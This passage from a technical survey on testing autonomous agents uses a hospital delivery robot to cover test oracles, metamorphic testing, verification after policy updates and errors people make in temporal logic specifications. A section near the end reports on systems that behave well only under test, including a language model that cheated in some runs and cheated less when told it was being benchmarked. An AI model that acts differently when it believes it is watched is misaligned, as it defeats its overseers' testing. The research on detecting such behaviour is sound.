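Learned robots fit this scheme less well. If the robot enters ward A and leaves without opening its drawer, the code cannot translate what it did, and from then on γ(N) permits everything, including deliveries to the wrong ward. Opening the drawer twice before anybody takes the parcel needs its own abstract action. In Vaandrager and Wißmann's coffee-machine example, the abstract output includes the number of times somebody had to intervene, and the nurse could count repeated attempts in the same way. But a neural policy rarely produces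 exactly the same wheel speeds twice, so a code is practical only if the concrete actions are already as coarse as "enterA". Another program then has to recognise "enterA" from the sensor readings, and the guarantee doesn't cover that program's mistakes.

### The Shonan proposal

After a March 2026 seminar at Shonan in Japan, a report by Zheng and colleagues and the research agenda that followed it recommended building the robot with an explicit symbolic world model, which is a record of objects, their properties, their relations and events. Neural networks fill in the record from the sensors, and the robot's planner reads it. Testers can then define conformance over the record without having to interpret the network's activations.

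One argument for testing with a world model is that existing measures of test coverage for neural networks are poor indicators of safety. Some count how many units a set of tests has activated, and Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that activating more units doesn't necessarily find more faults. With a world model, a tester can instead count the situations she has covered, such as "ward A is calling, a bed blocks the corridor and the door is shut". She can also create new tests by moving the bed instead of altering pixels.

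The research agenda gives examples of how the world model can be wrong. The perception network may leave out a pedestrian, or an uncertain relation may enter the model as a definite fact. A correct symbolic decision may also produce a movement towards the wrong coordinates. The reasoning can then be valid even though the model is wrong. If the hospital robot's camera misreads a sign, for example, the planner will correctly infer from its record that the parcel is in ward A when it is actually somewhere else.

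As a partial remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose labelling each symbol with its uncertainty, the sensors it came from and the conditions under which it is reliable. The perception network must also be able to output "unknown", and if its uncertainty gets too high, a simpler controller with verified safety properties takes over. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much certainty is enough. That decision is similar to choosing a tolerance, and the nurse is no better placed to make it.

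The evidence so far concerns parts of the proposal. The seminar report describes a drone that builds a symbolic world model of possible landing sites. A language model proposes safety rules, a logic program applies them, and people review the results. According to the report, the system was safer and easier to interpret than purely neural ones. The research agenda also cites TARGET, which turns traffic regulations into test scenarios for self-driving cars, and SAFE, which does the same with accident reports. These systems show that engineers can build useful symbolic models and generate tests from them.

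They don't show that a verdict about the world model is reliable for the physical robot. The agenda contains no experiments of its own and doesn't define a conformance relation for a world model whose facts are uncertain. It lists some of the theory needed for such a definition as open problems, including how to preserve properties when turning neural outputs into symbols and how to combine uncertainty from several components.

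The proposal also depends on the designer's cooperation. Many learned policies turn images directly into movements and have no world model to inspect. A tester can build a separate world model using her own sensors. This is better for judging what has already happened, because its errors are less likely to coincide with the robot's, but it is much less useful for predicting what the robot will do next, because the policy doesn't use it.

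For the nurse's two sentences, a separate record may be enough. A tag on the door frame, a switch in the drawer and the label on the parcel could show whether !deliverA happened, without any neural network. But if she adds the rule "do not wake a sleeping patient", somebody will have to train a classifier to recognise sleep, and the verdict will depend on how accurate that classifier is.

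## Whether a failure counts when success may have been impossible

Suppose the tag on the door frame, the switch in the drawer and the label all work, and they show that ward A's parcel never arrived. Suppose also that beds blocked every corridor to the ward that afternoon. The record is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the robot was at fault. The nurse's two sentences don't either, because they apply in the same way whether or not delivery was possible.

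### Bugs relative to the best possible result

Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, argue that a policy is to blame for a failure only if another policy would have done better from the same state. Their experiments use classical planning, in which every action has a known cost and exactly one result. Two numbers then matter for a policy π and a state s:

- **c_π(s)** is the total cost of the policy's actions from s to the goal, or ∞ if it never gets there.
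- **h⋆(s)** is the cost of the cheapest plan from s to the goal, or ∞ if there is no plan.

The state s is a bug in π if

**c_π(s) > h⋆(s).**

The bug is qualitative if the policy misses the goal although a plan exists, and quantitative if the policy reaches the goal but a cheaper plan exists. Suppose the hospital robot can reach ward A in 4 minutes through the east corridor or in 7 through the west corridor, and cost is measured in minutes:

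| Situation | c_π(s) | h⋆(s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corridors open, robot goes east | 4 | 4 | no bug |
| Both open, robot goes west | 7 | 4 | quantitative bug |
| East blocked, robot goes west | 7 | 7 | no bug |
| East blocked, robot gives up | ∞ | 7 | qualitative bug |
| Both blocked, robot gives up | ∞ | ∞ | no bug |

A bug here is a state from which something goes wrong later, though the robot's next action may be good. Judging each action separately would therefore miss some failures. Suppose two doors lead into ward A and extra walking isn't penalized. A robot at one door can harmlessly walk to the other, since it can still enter there. But if it makes the same choice at both doors, it will walk back and forth forever without entering.

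For safety rules, a program can often find the decision that led to a failure. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) calls a state safe if some policy could avoid all danger from there, however the environment behaves. A fault is a decision that can take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one. The paper's best search algorithm found faults in 86% of the dangerous runs analysed, and nearly always found exactly one in each of those runs.

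### How test oracles avoid solving the planning problem

To apply the definition directly, a tester has to know h⋆(s), which means finding the best plan. But people train policies mainly for problems where planning is too slow. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore use test oracles that confirm some bugs and miss others. Each oracle looks for an upper bound u(s), the cost of some plan that certainly exists. If u(s) < c_π(s), then

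**h⋆(s) ≤ u(s) < c_π(s),**

and s is a bug. A lower bound cannot replace u(s). The straight-line distance might show that no robot could reach ward A in under 3 minutes, but this doesn't make 7 minutes too long.

A tester can get an upper bound by improving the policy's own plan with Aras, a program that searches near the plan for shortcuts. If the policy found no plan, the tester can run an ordinary planning program for a limited time, and any plan it finds proves that the policy has a qualitative bug.

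Another way to tell whether a failure was avoidable is to compare the state with an easier one. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) reason in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* that if a policy succeeds in a hard situation and fails in an easier one, the second failure was avoidable. For example, a robot that gets past two beds but gets stuck when one is removed has a bug, and testers can tell this without knowing the best route. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which testers check whether the results of related runs fit together as they should, instead of checking each result against a known answer.

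Eniser and colleagues wrote the "easier than" relations by hand for three simulated tasks. In a highway game, removing a car from the road ahead makes a state easier. Their oracle found an average of 553 bugs in this game, while a perfect oracle, which they could compute only for this game, found 589. In a moon-landing game, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so a tester who counted every failure as a bug would have been wrong at least half the time.

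Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive such relations automatically from the planning model. State t simulates state s if every action possible in s is also possible in t and leads to a state that again simulates its counterpart. Every plan for s then works from t too. They use a version with numbers, a function D with

**D(s, t) ≤ h⋆(s) − h⋆(t).**

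Suppose state s has a bed in the corridor, state t doesn't, and the program has calculated that removing the bed saves at least 2 minutes. If the robot takes 9 minutes from s, a plan of at most 7 minutes must exist from t. If the robot takes 8 minutes from t, it therefore has a bug, even though it was faster than from s. The method also works when s is slightly easier than t, as long as the program can put an upper bound on the difference.

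### Comparing a policy with others from the same training run

Training produces many intermediate versions of a policy, which engineers usually throw away. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses them to get upper bounds. If any earlier version reaches the goal from a state s more efficiently than the final policy does, then s is a bug in the final policy.

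An earlier version of the policy can help reveal a bug even if it would never reach the goal from s. Suppose the final policy takes 4 minutes to reach the lift and 6 more to reach ward A. An older version gets lost on the way to the lift, but needs only 3 minutes to get from the lift to ward A. Following the final policy to the lift and the older version from there would take 7 minutes, so taking 10 is a bug in the final policy.

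The experiment covered ten planning domains, with policies of a type called ASNets, neural networks designed for planning problems. The researchers picked 20 versions for comparison and ran five of them for each test state. Random walks had produced the pools of test states, and each oracle checked up to 100 states per task. Across all domains, the policy under test solved about 29,000 of the states that every oracle processed and failed on about 11,700. In Ferry and Miconic it solved every one. The table shows the share of unsolved states in the other eight domains that each oracle proved to be bugs:

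| Domain | Unsolved states | Search | Easier states | Other policies | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 675 | 27.3% | 5.3% | 35.4% | 75.0% |
| Childsnack | 2,493 | 2.7% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Floortile | 2,569 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Rovers | 1,956 | 98.6% | 49.7% | 44.1% | 99.2% |
| Satellite | 65 | 64.6% | 10.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 3,076 | 60.1% | 10.5% | 6.1% | 73.2% |
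| Spanner | 611 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Transport | 282 | 64.9% | 91.5% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

The combined oracle's parts share upper bounds, which helps explain why it found far more in Blocksworld than any single method. It found a better plan than the policy's for between 17.6% (Ferry) and 79.8% (Spanner) of the states the policy solved.

In Childsnack, the combined oracle flagged only about 80 of the 2,493 unsolved states. The experiment cannot determine whether each of the other 2,400 or so has no plan, in which case the policy is not to blame, or has a plan that no oracle found. An oracle can miss a plan that exists, as happened in Floortile, where search alone flagged nothing while the other policies exposed about 240 bugs.

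The first case can also be very common. In the 2022 experiments, Steinmetz and colleagues wrote perfect oracles for three domains in which an agent can get irreversibly stuck. Of the states their policies failed to solve, an average of 4.6% were solvable in Floortile, 1.1% in MatchingBlocksworld and none in Spanner. A tester who treated every missed goal as a fault would have been wrong at least 95% of the time in these domains. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the random walks had led the agent into many unsolvable states.

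To show that a policy isn't to blame for a failure, a tester must prove that no better plan exists. Jain and colleagues could often prove this for safety rules, and their programs decided most test states in a fraction of a second. But like the planning oracles, their programs need a model of the agent's surroundings, and a robot that works from camera images usually doesn't have one.

### Tests of vision-language-action robots

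A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, tested five such models on two simulated robot arms and four tasks, such as picking up an object or putting one object into another. They started from 1,864 successful runs and changed each in five ways, which gave 9,320 new runs:

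- Replacing the verb with a synonym, adding an object 10 cm from the target, or slightly changing the light should leave the arm's path nearly unchanged.
- Negating the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") should change the path.
- Moving the target should change the path roughly in proportion.

They compared paths using the Fréchet distance, which matches two paths in order, as the Skorokhod metric does, but ignores timing. They also ran the usual symbolic oracle, a program that checks whether the objects end up where the task requires.

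| Tolerance | Only the symbolic oracle | Only the path comparison | Both | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 7,822 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 6,286 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 5,177 |

(The paper prints 8882 where the table has 882, but its own total requires the smaller number.)

The path comparison flagged 77%, 48% and 25% of the runs at the three tolerances. These shares depend heavily on the tolerances, which Valle and colleagues set near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of distances in a preliminary analysis. They call the violations only potential faults. Taking a different but equally good path around a new object is not a fault. Two experts examined a sample of 192 failures and found that the path comparison had mainly detected detours, unstable movements and collisions, while the symbolic oracle had mainly detected unfinished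 tasks.

The argument from easier states gives a firmer result for some of these runs. Changing "pick" to "grab" does not change the scene, and the task is possible because the arm has just succeeded with "pick". If the arm then fails to pick up the apple when told to "grab" it, the failure was avoidable, and the run reveals a qualitative bug without any planning model.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests what such robots do when the task is impossible. Its 2,826 tasks include instructions that contradict themselves, name missing objects, misdescribe where things are, or ask for something physically infeasible. The paper pairs each task with a possible version and examines cases where the robot completed the possible version but not the impossible one. In these cases, all eight models often began along much the same path as in the possible version and kept moving towards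 the original target. Telling them to check first whether the task made sense did not reliably help. Under the definition c_π(s) > h⋆(s), none of these failures is a bug, because no policy could have succeeded. But a nurse would still want to know if a hospital robot keeps pushing against a bed.

### Two standards applied to the same run

The nurse's sentences and the comparison with the optimum disagree in both directions:

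| What happens after ?requestA | The two sentences | The optimum |
|---|---|---|
| The way is clear, and the robot reports failure | conforms | qualitative bug |
| The way is clear, and the robot takes the 7-minute route | conforms | quantitative bug |
| Everything is blocked, and the robot pushes against a bed without ever answering | fails | no bug |
| Everything is blocked, and the robot reports failure | conforms | no bug |

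She would side with the optimum in the first row and with her own sentences in the third. In the second row, she may not care about the three minutes.

The optimum also depends on a goal and a quantity to minimize, which somebody has to specify. If the east corridor passes the isolation ward and the nurse forbids that route, a robot that obeys her takes 7 minutes. A planning model that minimizes only time would treat the forbidden route as optimal, so the obedient robot would be wrongly reported as having a bug. The nurse would have to remove that route from the model for the comparison to be useful to her.

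"Possible" also needs a definition. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark on when robots should decline an instruction, separates tasks that are physically impossible in the scene from tasks that the robot lacks the capability to do. If a closed door stops a robot without arms, h⋆(s) is infinite for that robot, even though a porter could open the door and walk in. The failure should not count against the robot's behavior, but it may mean that the ward bought an unsuitable robot.

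### Adding a feasibility condition to a coarse specification

The nurse wants the robot to deliver if it can and to report failure otherwise. She could add assumptions about the environment that excuse the robot when it can't deliver, but she would have to list every kind of obstacle in advance. In *Good-Enough Synthesis*, Almagor and Kupferman (2020) offer a condition that needs no such list. They call a sequence of inputs hopeful if some sequence of outputs would satisfy the specification. The system must satisfy the specification on every hopeful sequence, but may fail on the others.

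Excusing the robot whenever success was impossible excuses too much if the condition is applied to a whole day. If the rule is "deliver after every request" and the nine o'clock delivery is impossible, nothing the robot does can satisfy the rule that day, so it may ignore all the later requests. The nurse needs to apply the condition to each request separately.

The condition can also require foresight. Suppose the robot must choose a corridor before it can see which one is blocked, and it has no time to turn back. Whichever it chooses, it will sometimes fail when the other choice would have succeeded. Eniser and colleagues account for such bad luck by counting a state as a bug only if the policy's chance of failure is higher than the lowest chance any policy could achieve. For the hospital robot, the fair comparison is with policies that see no more than it does.

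Several robots can all be blameless while nothing gets done. Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, examine strategies that may violate a specification whenever no alternative would have satisfied it in the same situation. In their example, two processes must each eventually send a message, and each waits for the other to go first. If the other never sends its message, the joint task fails anyway, so neither is at fault for waiting. Similarly, two robots that each carry half of an order could wait for each other at the storeroom door all day without either being at fault. Finkbeiner and Passing propose a stricter condition that also compares how soon strategies make progress.

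For one robot and one request, the nurse could write her condition with a time limit. Let s be the state when ward A calls, and let h⋆(s) be the time of the fastest plan that obeys all her other rules:

- If h⋆(s) ≤ 15 minutes, the robot must deliver to ward A.
- If h⋆(s) > 15 minutes, it must report failure.

If the only question is which corridors are open, a program with a floor plan can calculate h⋆(s) for the nurse almost immediately by finding the fastest route. Harder cases, with lifts, charging and several parcels, need the oracles described above. When the robot reports failure, the program looks for a plan of at most 15 minutes. If it finds one, the robot is at fault and the nurse can read the plan as evidence. If it proves there is none, the report was correct. If it runs out of time, the verdict is "undecided".

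The robot needs a similar test to decide when to report. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search buildings for objects that may not be there, found that simply adding a "not found" action can make an agent give up too early. Under the nurse's condition, giving up too early would be a fault whenever the program found a plan.

The verdict also depends on the point from which the program checks whether success was possible. If the robot wastes its charge on a detour and stops in the corridor with a flat battery, no plan can succeed from there. A program that checked only the final state would therefore excuse the failure, while one that checked from the time of ward A's request would find that the robot could have made the delivery. But if somebody pushes a bed into the last open corridor after the request, the program has to calculate again from that moment, because the robot did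 not cause the obstruction.

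## Whether a verdict still holds after the agent changes

Suppose the robot passes all its tests on Monday, including the nurse's condition that it must deliver whenever a delivery is possible. On Wednesday the manufacturer installs a new version of the policy. Monday's results describe a policy that the ward no longer uses. A tester who pools them with results from Friday violates the test hypothesis that all the results come from a single fixed model.

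An update changes the policy's weights, the numbers that training sets in a neural network. A robot that keeps learning on the ward also changes them, in smaller steps. A tester could keep the hypothesis formally true by treating the weights and the learning program as part of the robot's state, so that one very large model covers the whole week. This wouldn't help her much, because Monday's tests would have explored only the part of that model with Monday's weights.

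An agent with a memory can behave differently over time even if its weights stay the same. For example, a language-model agent may save notes in a file and read them before its next job. The hypothesis still holds, since the memory belongs to one fixed model, but testing gets harder. A tester who clears the memory before each test learns only how the agent behaves with an empty memory. If she doesn't clear it, each test can affect the next.

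A policy that recognises tests can behave differently outside them without changing. For example, a robot might deliver carefully while an inspector follows it and carelessly on an ordinary night. One fixed model describes both behaviours, but the inspector will never observe the careless one, however often she comes.

Runtime monitoring still works after the agent changes, but it checks only past runs. Anyone who wants to rely on tests from before the change has to prove that the change was harmless or find out what it altered.

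### Changes that cannot break a rule

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) looked for kinds of change that are harmless whatever the agent's task. Each agent follows a plan written as a finite automaton, much like the nurse's diagram. Before the agent is deployed, a program searches the whole plan to confirm that every possible run obeys the rules. After deployment, the agent makes small random changes to its plan, and after each one the program has to confirm that the rules still hold.

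Suppose the hospital robot's plan is the nurse's six-step diagram, and it has to obey two rules. It must never enter the isolation ward, and it must eventually answer every request from ward A with a delivery or a failure report. Both rules hold at the start. The table shows which of them are certain to hold after three kinds of change:

| Change to the plan | Never enter the isolation ward | Answer every request from ward A |
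|---|---|---|
| Delete !reportFailure from "A waiting" | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Redirect ?requestA so that it leads from idle back to idle | guaranteed | needs a check |
| Add a new action from "A waiting" to idle | needs a check | needs a check |

Deletion is safe because it only removes runs. If L is the set of runs that a plan allows, then

**L(new plan) ⊆ L(old plan),**

so any rule that all the old runs obeyed still holds. Gordon notes that this may seem surprising, since deleting a step between a request and its answer looks as if it should break the second rule. In fact, the runs that used that step disappear along with it.

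The guarantee covers only rules about what happens in every run. If the robot deleted !deliverA instead, it would report failure after every request and still obey both rules, though it would violate a modal specification that marks !deliverA as required. If it deleted both answers, it would get stuck after the first request. The second rule would hold just because Gordon's definition counts only infinite runs, and no infinite run would contain a request from ward A. Gordon leaves it to the learning program to avoid such useless plans.

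Redirecting ?requestA adds no new actions or reachable states, so the robot still can't enter the isolation ward. But staff in ward A can now press their button forever without getting an answer. Gordon proves that if a kind of change can create a new endless repetition, it isn't guaranteed to preserve rules of the form "after every request, eventually an answer".

When several agents follow separate plans, a redirection can also break a rule that forbids an action. Gordon's example is a lander on another planet that works with two rovers. Redirecting one of the lander's steps lets the team reach a combination of states that it couldn't reach before. Deletion remains safe for the whole team. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without anyone having to recheck the joint plan.

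### Rechecking only what changed

Suppose the robot learns a new action, !leaveAtDesk, which takes it from "A waiting" to idle. The plan already had steps between those two states, so the robot can't reach any new states. For the first rule, the program only has to check that !leaveAtDesk doesn't mean entering the isolation ward.

For the second rule, both existing steps from "A waiting" to idle are answers to the request, so the new step must also be an answer and must not be a new request. Leaving a parcel at the desk is neither a delivery nor a failure report, so the program rejects the change. The rejection is correct here, because the robot could leave every parcel at the desk and never answer. But the program would also reject the change if the robot always reported failure immediately afterwards, because it checks only the changed step.

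A new step between two states that had no connection can affect much more of the plan. In that case, the program repeats its search from the state where the new step begins and skips everything before it.

Gordon timed these methods on random plans for three agents with 45 states each, which gives 45³ = 91,125 joint states. The times are averages over 30 runs and include rebuilding the joint plan where necessary:

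| Change | Type of rule | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step redirected or added at random | forbidden action | 0.40 s | 0.001 s | about 350 times |
| One step redirected or added at random | required answer | 0.77 s | 0.09 s | about 8 times |
| New action between connected states | forbidden action | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 times |
| New action between connected states | required answer | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million times |

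In that last experiment, half of the fast program's results were false alarms. The full check also kept running after it found a violation and reported an average of 12,553 errors, which probably accounts for much of its 48 minutes. Gordon replies that the fast program can reject a long series of changes and find an acceptable one before the full check has finished with the first. This is a good argument if the agent has many alternatives to try.

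### Why these results don't carry over to neural weights

A program can compute which runs a change to an automaton might add, but nobody can tell this from a change in a network's weights. One training step usually alters many weights, and each can affect the policy's choice in a great many states. Deletion also has no simple counterpart in a network. If a deterministic policy stops choosing an action in some state, it has to choose another, so it gains new runs as well as losing old ones. Blocking the action from outside has the same effect if the policy then takes its next choice.

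In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region of weights around the current ones in which every network meets the specification. An update that stays inside the region needs no new check.

We can find such a region by hand for the small battery network from the section on symbols. That policy worked if max(x − y, 0) was greater than b, the output for "recharge", and recharged otherwise. In that network, b was 0.5. Of the states where it may work, only those with x = y are dangerous. In those states max(x − y, 0) is 0, so the policy correctly recharges for every b ≥ 0. If training produced b = −0.2, the program would use the nearest safe value, b = 0. The safe region also contains b = 10, which would make the robot recharge forever.

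In general, the region T must contain the current weights and satisfy

**E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.**

Here φ measures how badly a network with weights θ′ handles an input x whose correct answer is y, E is the average over the data, and δ is the worst acceptable average. Finding the largest such region is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search among simple shapes, such as boxes that give each weight its own interval. The guarantee holds regardless of the data or training method that produced the update. If a network must preserve its performance on several earlier tasks, the program keeps its weights inside the regions for all of them.

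In tests on image classification, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to several languages, the method matched or beat established ways of preserving earlier abilities. φ measured accuracy in these experiments, so the guarantee applied to average accuracy on the old tasks. A hospital robot could get worse with medication and keep the same average if it got better with gloves. The specification also does not cover whole runs.

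Other researchers try to verify the updated network with less computation. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification as reusing the earlier result for a network with the same architecture and similar weights. A verification program typically splits a hard question into two cases, one where a ReLU unit is active and one where it is inactive, then splits those cases on other units, forming a tree. IVAN, the system from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), uses the old network's tree to guide its choice of splits for the new one. This saves time searching for good splits, but the program still has to prove each case for the new weights.

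*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses more of the proof, but only when the network stays the same and the question changes. Its program stores combinations of ReLU cases that it has found impossible. If no input in a region can produce a combination, no input in a smaller region inside it can either. This no longer follows if the weights change, because the new network may produce the combination.

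Reuse sometimes saves little time even when the network doesn't change. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied programs that store sets of middle-layer values known to lead to the right output. If the values for a new question fall inside a stored set, the program can skip the remaining layers. Their improved version was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier program, and they found networks for which storing sets is unlikely to save any time. A stored set would remain valid after an update that changed only the layers before it, but most training changes the later layers too.

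### Asking only about what may have changed

A ward that can't verify the new network can still make use of its description of the old robot. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems*, start from a list of the agent's preconditions and effects before the update. Their program works like this:

1. It collects a few observations of the updated agent, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting state. The experiments used ten.
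2. It compares them with the old description and marks the places that may have changed.
3. It queries the agent about those places only and corrects the description.

Suppose the old description says that the hospital robot can carry out deliver(parcel, ward) only if it is already carrying the parcel. After the update, the log records the robot accepting this instruction with an empty tray, fetching the parcel from the store and delivering it. The program then has to find out whether the robot must now not be carrying the parcel when it accepts the instruction, or whether this no longer matters. It can leave the other seven places in the description alone. It can then compare the nurse's rules with the corrected description.

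Nayyar and colleagues tested this on simulated planning agents. The table shows the average number of queries needed to reach the same accuracy when half the description had changed. Starting from scratch means using the method from *Asking the Right Questions*.

| Domain | Queries with the old description | Queries from scratch | Saving factor | Places in the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 61 | 316 | 5.2 | 402 |
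| Termes | 27 | 115 | 4.3 | 134 |
| Blocksworld | 11.4 | 40 | 3.5 | 52 |
| Satellite | 9 | 34 | 3.8 | 50 |
| Miconic | 7.7 | 32 | 4.2 | 36 |
| Gripper | 6.5 | 15 | 2.3 | 20 |

The method's weak point is its small number of observations. A new ability can show up in the log, but a lost one leaves no direct trace because the robot no longer uses it. If a change affects one action in twenty, ten randomly chosen observations will miss it about 60% of the time, and the program may then never test for it. Someone also has to know when to reassess the robot. A manufacturer's update has a date, but a robot that learns continuously would need a new assessment every week or so. The method also assumed that an action always has the same result in the same state, though Nayyar and colleagues planned to extend it to agents whose results vary.

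### When the agent behaves well only in the test

None of these methods detects a robot that recognises the inspector and behaves differently during the inspection, since its policy stays the same throughout. The same problem arose in the diesel scandal, in which millions of cars had defeat devices that made their exhaust cleaning less effective on the road than in the official test.

Dimitrova, Gazda and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance-Based Doping Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the word "doping" for any intentional change to a system's normal behaviour that goes against the interests of its users or of society. They look for it by driving a car almost, but not exactly, as the official test prescribes. A system H is clean if, for all inputs i₁ and i₂,

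**i₁ close to i₂ ⟹ H(i₁) close to H(i₂).**

The full definition applies this rule at every moment, provided the inputs have stayed close up to then. An engineer can define "close" with (τ, ε)-conformance or another relation with tolerances. A violation involves two runs, so a monitor that checks one run at a time can't detect doping.

In their case study, the input was a car's speed over time and the output was the total amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx) in its exhaust. They had data from three drives of a Nissan NV200 Evalia on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive without moving:

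| Drive | Planned difference from the official cycle | NOx |
|---|---|---|
| Official cycle (NEDC) | none | 180 mg/km |
| PowerNEDC | stronger acceleration at four points | 204 mg/km |
| SineNEDC | speed swings by up to 5 km/h in each direction | 584 mg/km |

In the SineNEDC drive, the inexperienced driver strayed from the planned speed by almost 16 km/h. Compared moment by moment, the speeds in this drive and the official one differed by up to 16.17 km/h. With a tolerance of 15 km/h, the two drives wouldn't count as close, and the car would pass even though its emissions had more than tripled. Official rules also allow the driver's timing to be off by one second, which reduces the largest difference to 14.24 km/h, so the drives do count as close. Their emissions differ by 404 mg/km, well above the 180 mg/km that Dimitrova and colleagues allowed, so the car is not clean. The PowerNEDC drive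 also counts as close to the official one, but its emissions were only 24 mg/km higher.

Dimitrova and colleagues call the result a strong indication of a defeat device. The result rests on one drive of each kind, and the verdict depends on how much extra NOx is acceptable. The planned swings in speed add accelerations of up to about 0.7 m/s², and an engine that works harder may emit more even without doping. The test could also miss a defeat device that recognised the rollers rather than the pattern of speeds, because the car's emissions would stay low in all three drives.

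A ward could check its robot in a similar way by repeating an inspection on an ordinary night without the inspector. The nurse would only need to know that a delivery shouldn't take twice as long when nobody is watching, not how long it should take. But she can only vary the things she suspects the robot recognises.

Language models that suspect they are being evaluated pose the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in which Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%.

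## Whether people can write and recognise the specification they mean

All these checks, including a repeat of the inspection without the inspector, compare the robot with something written down. If the nurse wrote the wrong rule, the robot can pass every check and still do what she wanted to prevent. Researchers have tested whether students, members of the public and specialists get short temporal logic rules like hers right, and the results are mostly poor.

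### Mistakes in writing temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after two of them heard a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience that knew some LTL noticed it. They then gave translation exercises to 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students from a later year who explained their reasoning aloud. The sentences were about a panel with three lights or a toy-like locomotive. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

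| Task | Students | Researchers | Students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put an English sentence into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People most often went wrong by leaving out "always". The nurse's rule for ward A was G (requestA → F (deliverA ∨ reportFailure)). Without the G, it becomes

**requestA → F (deliverA ∨ reportFailure).**

An LTL formula applies to the first step of a trace unless an operator extends it to later steps. The shorter rule therefore covers only a request that arrives at the first step. If the day begins with ?pause, the rule is satisfied, and the robot may ignore ward A until evening. A monitor would report "true" after the first event and stop checking.

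A later study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, asked people to write "Red is on exactly once", and 14 of them made the same mistake. In hospital terms, the nurse wants exactly one delivery to ward B and writes

**F (deliverB ∧ X G ¬deliverB).**

This requires a delivery with none after it. Three deliveries satisfy it, because the third is the last. To rule out the first two, she would have to write ¬deliverB U (deliverB ∧ X G ¬deliverB), which few people would come up with on the first attempt.

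About half of the 57 students also misread "until". They took "p until q" to allow for q never happening, which is what the weaker operator W means. If the nurse made this mistake in her rule about unrequested deliveries and wrote ¬deliverB U requestB, the robot would break the rule whenever ward B never called, even if it stayed away as she wished. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two further readings. In the first, p holds up to the moment when q becomes true. In the second, p must also become false at that moment. In everyday English, "Wait at the door until the nurse comes" suggests the second reading, but LTL uses the first, so the robot may go on waiting after she arrives.

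Training makes a large difference for some people. In the later study, students new to temporal logic wrote wrong formulas in 66% of their answers after reading a textbook, and in 63% of their answers to harder exercises after a lecture. Computer science students on a course about self-programming agents did much better. One class got 92% of the 2022 exercises right, although its error rate for writing formulas rose to 21% when the exercises also covered traces that end. Researchers at a specialist symposium got 34% of those formulas wrong, but they were short of time. A hospital could perhaps train one person to the level of the computer science class, but hardly every nurse who uses the robot.

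### Judging a finished rule

The nurse could leave the writing to an engineer and only check the result. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can do this. Their 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Each participant saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never moved. With each position came a rule in signal temporal logic that limited the blue robot's plans, and the participant chose one of three answers:

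- Every plan that obeys the rule wins.
- No plan can obey the rule.
- Some plan obeys the rule and loses.

Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules guaranteed a win, so somebody who always answered that the rule guaranteed a win would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. More than half of their answers were correct for rules that guaranteed a win, but fewer than half were correct for rules that let the blue robot lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

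Neither translating the symbols into English nor drawing the rule as a decision tree helped significantly. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable or made similar claims. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

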